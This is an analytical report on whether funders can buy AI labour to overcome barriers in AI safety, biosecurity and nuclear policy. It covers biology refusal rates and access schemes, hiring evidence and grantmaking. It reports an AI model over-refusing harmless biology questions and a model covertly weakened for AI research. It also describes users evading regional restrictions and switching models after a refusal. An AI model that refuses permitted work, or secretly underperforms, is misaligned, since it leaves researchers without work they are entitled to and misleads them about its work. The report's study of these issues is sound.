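Biologists also need permission to ask an AI model certain questions. AI companies worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so they train it to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that can block a conversation. When Anthropic announced stronger protections of this kind, it acknowledged that they might sometimes catch legitimate questions.

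How often this happens varies enormously between models. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a set of test questions developed at SecureBio, divided 542 questions into three groups:

| Group | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The most dangerous topics, such as how to evade DNA screening | 249 | Almost nobody |
| Research with some potential for misuse, such as general methods of engineering viruses | 149 | Verified researchers |
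| Harmless biology, including safe questions about sensitive subjects | 144 | Everyone |

Most AI models answer nearly all the harmless questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 97.2% for a model called Beam and 97.7% to 100% for the models it was compared with. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was far stricter, answering only 37.3% of harmless questions on 29 October 2026, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). A week later it answered 56.7%, still far below the other models, and refused about 99% of the dangerous questions. Anthropic had evidently improved its filters without giving up much protection.

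Many of those questions are deliberately close to dangerous subjects, so an ordinary biologist would get fewer refusals. But even a low refusal rate can disrupt a long job. If a filter blocks 2% of an agent's steps at random, a 50-step job has a 64% chance of at least one interruption. A person chatting with a model can rephrase a blocked question, but a funder who leaves a hundred agents running overnight may find that most of them stopped early.

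In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im (2026) describes how a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, asked several models about a way to remove human DNA from patients' samples, which makes it easier to find a pathogen by sequencing what is left. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, although biosecurity researchers want better sequencing of patients' samples. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wrote reports that Quick graded at 85%, ahead of the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%. The report from one of them, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost five cents. One question and one judge can't show which model is best at biology, but they show how easily a blocked researcher can switch to another model.

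People with bad intentions can also put a dangerous question to one model after another until they get an answer. Marshall and colleagues worry about this and want companies to agree on a minimum standard. If companies set the standard well, they could block a small number of truly dangerous questions everywhere and answer many more of the harmless ones.

### Deciding whom to trust

One solution is for companies to give verified researchers a less restricted model. OpenAI announced a programme like this with GPT-5 in August 2025, for selected customers in the life sciences and biodefence. But Marshall and colleagues found little guidance on how to run such schemes, and said that most policies assume a model is either open to the public or private.

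Defensive research needs these exceptions more than most science does, because a researcher looking for weaknesses in a DNA screening system has to ask for much the same help as someone who wants to exploit them. Several of the models in ABC-Bench refused to help test DNA screening.

Verifying customers takes more than checking that they work at a university. In September 2026 Anthropic described about 35 research efforts in one 30-day period that might have been concerning. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the people in Anthropic's five case studies were working scientists. They had got round the company's regional restrictions and hidden the purpose of their research, yet the company couldn't tell whether they meant harm. One wanted help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread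 more easily or evade immunity. A scheme that gave access to anyone with a laboratory and a publication record might have approved some of these people.

A stricter scheme would also favour large, established laboratories, which would find it easiest to prove they were legitimate. A programmer who had just moved into biosecurity, as Jeff Kaufman did, might have no scientific publications and no institution to vouch for them. Funders could help by introducing such people to the companies and paying for careful vetting, but they can't make the final decision. The law doesn't currently make it either. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked the five cases voluntarily.

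### Outsiders in AI safety

AI safety researchers don't generally need a clearance or a licensed laboratory, but the systems they study belong to a few companies. Anyone can pay to send questions to a released model. Interpretability researchers, however, need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret.

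In an Anthropic experiment, an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on Claude Sonnet 5's failings. An independent group with ten times the budget couldn't have bought access to that copy. It could have learned a lot by running the experiment on open-weight models, but it would still have had to argue that the result applied to Claude.

Companies publish long safety reports but choose what goes in them. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei proposes letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that Anthropic has begun doing this and that he wants the law to require it.

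This kind of access can produce information that outside research would not. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But very few groups will be invited, and a company can stop inviting them if it dislikes the results, which is a good argument for Amodei's legal requirement.

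A company can also limit how people use a model they have already paid for. Goldman (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had withdrawn a policy that covertly made Claude Fable 5 less useful for AI research. According to Fortune, the company cited national security as one reason for downgrading or rejecting some requests, and said its restrictions didn't affect the vast majority of programming and machine-learning work. For safety researchers, the most worrying part is the secrecy. If an agent fails at an experiment because its developer has secretly weakened it, the researcher may conclude that the idea was bad, which wastes much more time than an open refusal would.

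### Whether companies will sell their best models

Ajeya Cotra, who wants foundations to move from paying researchers to buying AI labour, told 80,000 Hours that the plan could fail if AI companies keep their best systems for themselves. The companies might also charge more than a foundation could afford, because they could use the same chips to build even better AI.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra thought the first problem would depend on competition. A company far ahead of its rivals could sell something slightly better than theirs while keeping a much stronger system private and using it to get further ahead. Investors would press a company with close rivals to sell what it had. Cotra expected the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when AI began to automate AI research, so she expected foundations to be able to buy good models at that stage. She was much less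 sure about what would happen after that.

A year later, Amodei wrote in his essay that the race was still close, with American companies rarely more than a few months apart. Yet *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Cotra's account of competition didn't cover the possibility that a company might withhold a model because it thinks selling it would be dangerous.

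Restricted access to AI models could become a lasting problem. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can Be Released Safely* (Faisal, 2026) summarises an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. According to that report, employees at the two companies were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited number of customers, or stop training more powerful models. A foundation would probably prefer limited sales to internal use only, but it would have to persuade the company to include it among the customers. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that both companies already release some models to selected partners first.

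OpenAI also showed how useful an unreleased model can be by using one to produce 722 mathematics papers. The model wasn't for sale when the papers came out. A foundation with $1 million to spend on proofs about safe AI systems could have bought a great deal of mathematical work from a released model, but it couldn't have used OpenAI's unreleased one.

Buyers still have fairly good access to AI models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the training delay doesn't affect the models already on sale, and customers can now get models at least as good as those used in the safety experiments that went well in 2026. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind American ones, so open-weight models from China offer a fallback if American companies stop selling. But a delay in access matters more as progress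 speeds up. If AI is improving twice as fast as before, being six months behind means missing as much progress as being a year behind used to. In Cotra's scenario of a twelve-month intelligence explosion, a foundation that was six months behind would miss half of it.

Governments can also cut off access to AI models. Security Buzz's *Frontier AI Just Got a Kill Switch for Hackers* reports that a US directive forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June 2026, three days after launch. Anthropic was selling newer versions by November, but any research team that had built its whole process around Fable 5 would have had to stop work the day it was disabled. Funders should probably insist that teams can switch between at least two companies' models and keep an open-weight model ready.

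### Protecting a budget against higher prices

Cotra's second worry, about price, hasn't come true so far. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, is cheaper than the version before it. A shortage of computing power could still raise prices sharply, so she suggests that foundations hold investments that should rise in value at the same time, such as shares in the chip company Nvidia. A foundation could also buy chips, rent them out, and take them back when it needed them.

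The table shows how this might work for a hypothetical foundation with $100 million that either keeps everything in cash or puts half into AI shares. The last two columns show how much computing the foundation could afford, compared with today.

| What happens | All cash | Half in AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Computing prices and AI shares both triple | 33% | 67% |
| Computing prices triple and shares stay the same | 33% | 33% |
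| Computing prices stay the same and shares halve | 100% | 75% |
| Computing prices and shares both halve | 200% | 150% |

The shares help if they rise with the price of computing. That seems plausible for a chip company during a shortage, but share prices also depend on what investors already expected. The third row is the most worrying for a foundation whose donors own AI shares, because those donors would lose money at the same time. Such a foundation may already have too much of this protection.

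Owning shares or chips does not guarantee access to the latest AI models. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to ABC News. A foundation that owned them could have bought more AI labour that evening, but not from the models whose release Anthropic had paused. Similarly, Cotra notes that a foundation that owned chips would need a deal with an AI company to run its latest model on them. Without a deal, it could still use the chips to run open-weight models. A foundation that fears losing access might therefore value a signed agreement with an AI company more than an investment in shares or chips.

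### What removes each barrier

Overcoming most of these barriers takes some money, but a funder also has to know whose permission is still needed and how long it usually takes to get.

| Barrier | Field | What usually removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of satellite images | Nuclear policy | Money |
| Lack of a high-containment laboratory | Biosecurity | Money, a licence and often years of building |
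| Lack of trust in unofficial talks | Nuclear policy | Years of contact |
| Secret documents | Nuclear policy and some biosecurity | A government's decision |
| Closed weapons sites | Nuclear policy | The inspected government's decision |
| Refused biology questions | Biosecurity | A company's decision, or a different model |
| Unreleased models and secret weights | Mainly AI safety | A company's decision, and sometimes a government's |

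An AI company can lift its own restrictions very quickly. Anthropic withdrew its covert limit on AI research about a day after launching the model, and Opus 5.5 became much more willing to discuss biology within a week. But a company can also reimpose restrictions just as quickly. Trust between negotiators takes far longer to build, but a new software filter won't remove it.

A company's decision can also have a larger effect than years of grants. Rojas reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from making its models more capable to projects that included alignment. McAleese estimated in 2025 that the whole field of technical AI safety was gaining about 126 people a year, so Anthropic's decision added nearly a year's growth. Those employees also had access to the company's models, while outsiders would have had to negotiate for it.

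Nuclear policy and biosecurity have no company that could do the same for them. Much of what these fields lack depends on governments, and the Livermore workshop noted that almost nobody works between government and industry. AI labour could free up time for the few who do by taking over their reading and drafting. Training more of them would take years, but a foundation can pay for it without anyone's permission.

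## What funders, employers and researchers report

Reports from AI safety suggest that employers do not yet find it easier to get work done with the people they have, and that funders do not yet find it easier to spend their money well. We would expect both to have become easier if AI labour were already making up for missing researchers. The field now has plenty of beginners, but experienced people are still very hard to find, and AI seems to have made employers want them more. There is much less evidence from biosecurity and nuclear policy.

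### Twenty-three interviews in AI safety

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They came from AI companies, think tanks, non-profits, safety businesses, government bodies and foundations. Most interviews were about technical research, and fewer covered policy.

The main shortage they described was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Employers therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. A few large organisations had room to grow but were held back by their own headcount rules, so neither more money nor more applicants would have helped.

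Some teams at the leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years. Senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than junior ones. The senior engineers noticed when an agent's code was badly designed and told it what to fix, whereas juniors often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, and more people who can choose good research questions and direct AI systems.

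AI most easily replaces junior staff, who were never the scarcest, and this counts against the idea that AI labour can replace scarce people. It does make seniors more productive, and a senior engineer probably needs less time than a junior to check each hour of an agent's work. But most seniors learned their work as juniors, so if employers stop hiring beginners, they will have fewer supervisors in ten years. Funders might accept that if they expect AI to transform research before then, but they should not if they want nuclear experts in 2045.

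Interviews like these can show what employers worry about, but they are a poor way to measure how common each worry is. MATS Research summarised impressions from the interviews and did not count how many of the 23 people mentioned each problem. It also chose the organisations, and it has an interest in the answers because it runs a training programme and depends on donations. The forecasts about junior jobs are untested. When a commenter asked how well the predictions in the group's 2024 report had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked. The interviews took place before companies released the strongest models of 2026, so employers might now give different answers.

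### A surplus of beginners

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews roughly three years of published writing about hiring by people in the field. It projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, which is more than most estimates of the size of the whole field. Some people probably complete more than one. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also leave places empty.

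A training programme with empty places has already paid for them, so its problem isn't money. Either very few applicants are good enough or reviewers are missing some who are. The second explanation is plausible because a few programmes get thousands of applications per round, which leaves reviewers little time for each one. The people who run these programmes are generally sceptical of letting AI judge applicants, except to reject obvious mismatches.

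Some people who run training programmes argue that the bigger shortage is now outside research, in programme managers, heads of operations, founders and people who can build up the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives some support to this. Openings for such generalists can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Employers tend to want someone both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly hear from committed juniors or from experienced people who don't much care about AI safety. Without a head of operations, an organisation may have to put off hiring several researchers.

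The claim is believable, but nobody has measured it. The review relies partly on anecdotes, unpublished data and five interviews with operations staff, and its author had worked in AI safety for only four months. It found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders and almost no public information on what policy organisations need. Employers may also be looking in the wrong places. The author wrote that there were hardly any experienced field-builders outside AI safety and the effective altruism movement, but a commenter pointed to environmental, labour and religious movements, which have employed organisers for decades.

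Agents can probably take over some of this work, such as processing invoices or drafting contracts, but they are less likely to replace the person who notices that two colleagues have stopped speaking to each other. The people MATS Research interviewed said that much of the knowledge needed in policy jobs, such as when to raise an issue and whom to approach, can't be learned from reading.

### Biosecurity wants more people

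Coefficient Giving's staff think biosecurity is now more neglected than AI safety. Abbey, who works on the foundation's capacity-building team, writes in *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* (2026) that biosecurity probably deserves more attention than AI safety at the margin, and asks organisations that train people for AI safety to add biosecurity programmes. Abbey could name only one organisation devoted entirely to building the biosecurity field, though commenters added several programmes that cover it. Coefficient Giving also opened a call for biosecurity proposals in April, with first-stage applications limited to 500 words.

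*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* cites an estimate that about 160 people work full time on preventing the worst biological disasters, roughly a tenth of the number in AI safety. It says the main constraint is a shortage of people, and that research training programmes are limited most by a shortage of mentors. It suggests that even 20 or 30 minutes of a mentor's time each week could decide whether someone changes career. This is the personal view of somebody whose job is to encourage students to enter such fields, but the AI safety interviews also report a shortage of senior people's time.

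The two fields seem to need different workers, though. The same post calls for people who know supply chains, logistics or government. *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*, a list from a member of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, includes stockpiling protective equipment, expanding food stockpiles, and designing respirators and clean rooms that people can make themselves. An agent could compare suppliers or improve a design, but a person would still have to sign the contracts and find a warehouse.

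None of these sources contains hiring data. There seems to be no biosecurity equivalent of even the 23 interviews, so it isn't clear how many jobs are vacant, how long they stay vacant or whether AI has changed whom employers want. Nearly 40 people had applied to run local versions of an introductory biosecurity course three weeks before the deadline, which hints at interest from newcomers. If biosecurity follows AI safety, it could soon have many more beginners than its mentors can handle.

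### Guards and engineers, but no survey of nuclear analysts

The best recent evidence on nuclear jobs is about the Americans who protect nuclear weapons, materials and power stations, rather than nuclear policy experts. It comes from *Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026), which used 17 interviews and a discussion among 12 specialists. The US government's National Nuclear Security Administration paid for the study.

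In 2020 the agency calculated that it would need 2,369 staff by 2026, but its 2026 budget request was for 2,003, about 15% fewer. It didn't ask for the money to employ the other 366 people, so the gap doesn't show that it couldn't find them. The agency may be short of funding, or its leaders may no longer believe the old target.

The evidence of a shortage of experience is better. Across the agency, its laboratories and its production sites, about 18% of staff could retire, while more than half have spent less than five years at their location. McAllister also cites a 2022 study by RAND, an American research organisation, which found relatively few mid-career people in many parts of the nuclear workforce. Air Force officials said almost all their nuclear security posts were filled, but they were short of mid-level officers with real expertise. A count of vacancies would not show that shortage,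 just as the number of fellowship graduates in AI safety does not show the field's shortage of supervisors.

A funder can learn little from these findings about the researchers who study arms control, deterrence or China's missile programme. Nobody appears to have published a recent survey of hiring at the think tanks and universities where they work. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers could cheaply provide some of the missing evidence by publishing how many rejected applications its reviewers would have supported if it had had more money.

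### Small sums for AI use

Funders have started paying for AI use, but mostly in small amounts or as part of larger grants. Coefficient Giving buys AI subscriptions and credits for many of its grantees. No major funder seems to have published what share of its spending goes to AI use.

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* offers researchers up to $1,000 of credits and reviews applications four times a year. That is enough to test an idea, but Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents three times as much for a single research question, and Anthropic's nine agents used about $18,000 in April. A researcher repeating Anthropic's experiment would use up the credits on the first day.

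Larger programmes tend to fund AI use together with other costs. The UK AI Security Institute has raised £27 million for its Alignment Project from several governments, companies and charities, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The money pays for researchers' time as well as computing, so the total doesn't show how much will go to AI labour.

Coefficient Giving also tried funding AI tools for forecasting and careful reasoning, which could have helped all three fields. According to its *Request for Proposals*, it stopped taking applications in February 2026, announced later that month that it was winding down its forecasting fund, and expected to support fewer of the proposals than it had planned. The money was for building tools rather than running them, but a funder that expected AI to soon supply much of the field's judgement might have spent more.

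There seems to be no public record of a grant like the $100 million ones Marius Hobbhahn proposed in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*. He says he had already pitched the idea to several funders, and one response was that funders should first understand the research areas in more detail. Hobbhahn replied that announcing the money would give researchers a reason to work out those details. Both points are reasonable, but a funder can follow Hobbhahn's advice by announcing the programme and committing only to the $5 million first stage.

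### Somebody has to approve the grants

A foundation that spends money on AI labour still has to decide where the money should go. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving recruitment post from May 2026, estimates that one new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, that money will usually go unspent for another year. It often hires fewer people in a round than it wanted, and it extended the deadline for this round because too few people had applied.

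A commenter on *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* concluded that if grantmakers' time is the limit, new grants for automated research would reduce funding for other work even if the foundation had plenty of money, because grantmakers would have less time for that work.

Other funders have the same problem. *FAR.AI Grant Program* considers only researchers whom trusted experts have nominated, because it lacks the staff to evaluate more. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* says that Coefficient Giving regularly takes months to evaluate a grant. Small grants for AI use are especially difficult. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a new fund for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, including for computing credits, and says that large funders often can't evaluate grants of this size cost-effectively. A foundation that spends $3,000 worth of staff time on a request for $5,000 of credits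 might do just as well to approve every applicant who seems honest.

Some people doubt that the shortage is so severe. Scott Alexander, who sometimes works as a temporary grantmaker for another funder, commented that he could immediately name five organisations that could use another $10 million well. He said his colleagues investigate for a month or two and then direct millions on fairly simple grounds, such as an organisation seeming good and short of money, and he asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same.

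The foundation answered that some organisations want money from other sources, some could use more but not well enough to meet its standard, and others were waiting to be assessed. It also wants its grantmakers to spend more time identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than assessing applications. The shortage is therefore real, but it partly results from how the foundation has chosen to work. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker there when it was still called Open Philanthropy, said that a lack of staff had held back its technical safety grants, but that a search for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

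The time Cotra spent per grant varied widely. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, leaving many researchers without promised grants, she made about 50 emergency grants in roughly six weeks. She later put far more thought into a single narrow programme for testing AI agents, which gave out $25 million. She thought the deeper work improved her decisions, though she told 80,000 Hours that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much across ten areas with less effort.

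Large grants for AI labour could get round the shortage, because one decision would move a lot of money. Hobbhahn's three stages total $127 million. The comparison below uses invented figures for a grantmaker's time: 20 hours on an ordinary $450,000 grant and 300 hours on each stage of an automation grant.

| How the foundation spends the money | Total | Decisions | Grantmakers' hours | Hours per $1 million |
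|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grants | $127 million | 282 | 5,640 | 44 |
| One automation project that passes every stage | $127 million | 3 | 900 | 7 |
| Ten first-stage projects, one of which gets the later grants | $172 million | 12 | 3,600 | 21 |
| Fifty first-stage projects, one of which gets the later grants | $372 million | 52 | 15,600 | 42 |

The amount of staff time saved depends on how many first-stage projects go on to the larger grants. If one in ten does, the foundation still needs less than half as much staff time per dollar as for ordinary grants. If only one in fifty does, it saves almost no staff time and has spent $245 million on projects that went no further. The success rate might be good for monitoring, where Hobbhahn is most confident, but not for conceptual research, where he expects many early failures.

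A billion-dollar grant for AI labour would require fewer decisions than many smaller grants, but more time from a foundation's most senior staff, who may be even scarcer. Cotra explained that a grant at her foundation typically began with a junior employee and then needed approval from two to four layers of managers. A billion-dollar grant would need a different process, because nobody would leave that choice to a junior employee. Senior staff might also hesitate for a long time, since a foundation that spent $10 billion too early could end up achieving nothing with it.

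A simpler option is to add an AI budget to grants the foundation has already approved. It knows these teams, so giving each an extra 10% for agents would take very little investigation. Some teams would waste the money, particularly those with nobody free to check the agents' work. But the foundation would learn which kinds of work benefit from agents and could use that evidence when it considers its first $100 million grant.

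### More code than finished software

Employers can easily misjudge how much AI is helping them, so their reports are worth comparing with measured output. The best measurements come from software development, where AI has been useful the longest.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. Those figures would fit a simple model in which coding takes up a little over a third of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The real explanation is probably messier, but a safety team that runs nearly three times as many experiments may not be learning three times as much. The download figures suggest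 a similar problem for think tanks, which could publish 30% more reports without officials reading any more of them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports a more favourable result. The study followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise. This is good evidence against the view that AI simply floods a company with bad code.

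It is weaker evidence about research. Developers who have been told to double their output can split one change into two. If the number of changes doubles and the share reversed stays the same, the company also has twice as many mistakes to undo, and its reviewers have twice as many changes to read. More importantly, bad code often breaks something, which alerts people to the mistake. A mistaken estimate of China's warheads produces no such failure, so a nuclear think tank could double its output and see no rise in corrections because nobody had found the errors.

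Google DeepMind has a stronger incentive than most organisations to automate research, and at least as much access to AI. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The 88% doesn't measure human effort, because steering a change might take two minutes where writing it used to take a day. Still, the company could leave only about one change in eight entirely to AI, even though code is unusually easy to test.

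That report is from October, and the company's view may be changing. In an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Google DeepMind also employs many experts who can direct agents and check their work, so a small biosecurity group would probably gain less from the same models.

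Nobody seems to have made comparable measurements in catastrophic-risk research, although a large funder could do so fairly cheaply. It could give $25,000 for AI use to each of 20 grantees, chosen at random from 40 similar ones, and a year later ask experts to judge all 40 teams' work without knowing which teams had received the money. The AI budgets would total $500,000. With only 40 teams, the experts would probably miss a small improvement, but they should notice one as large as the argument for buying AI labour implies.
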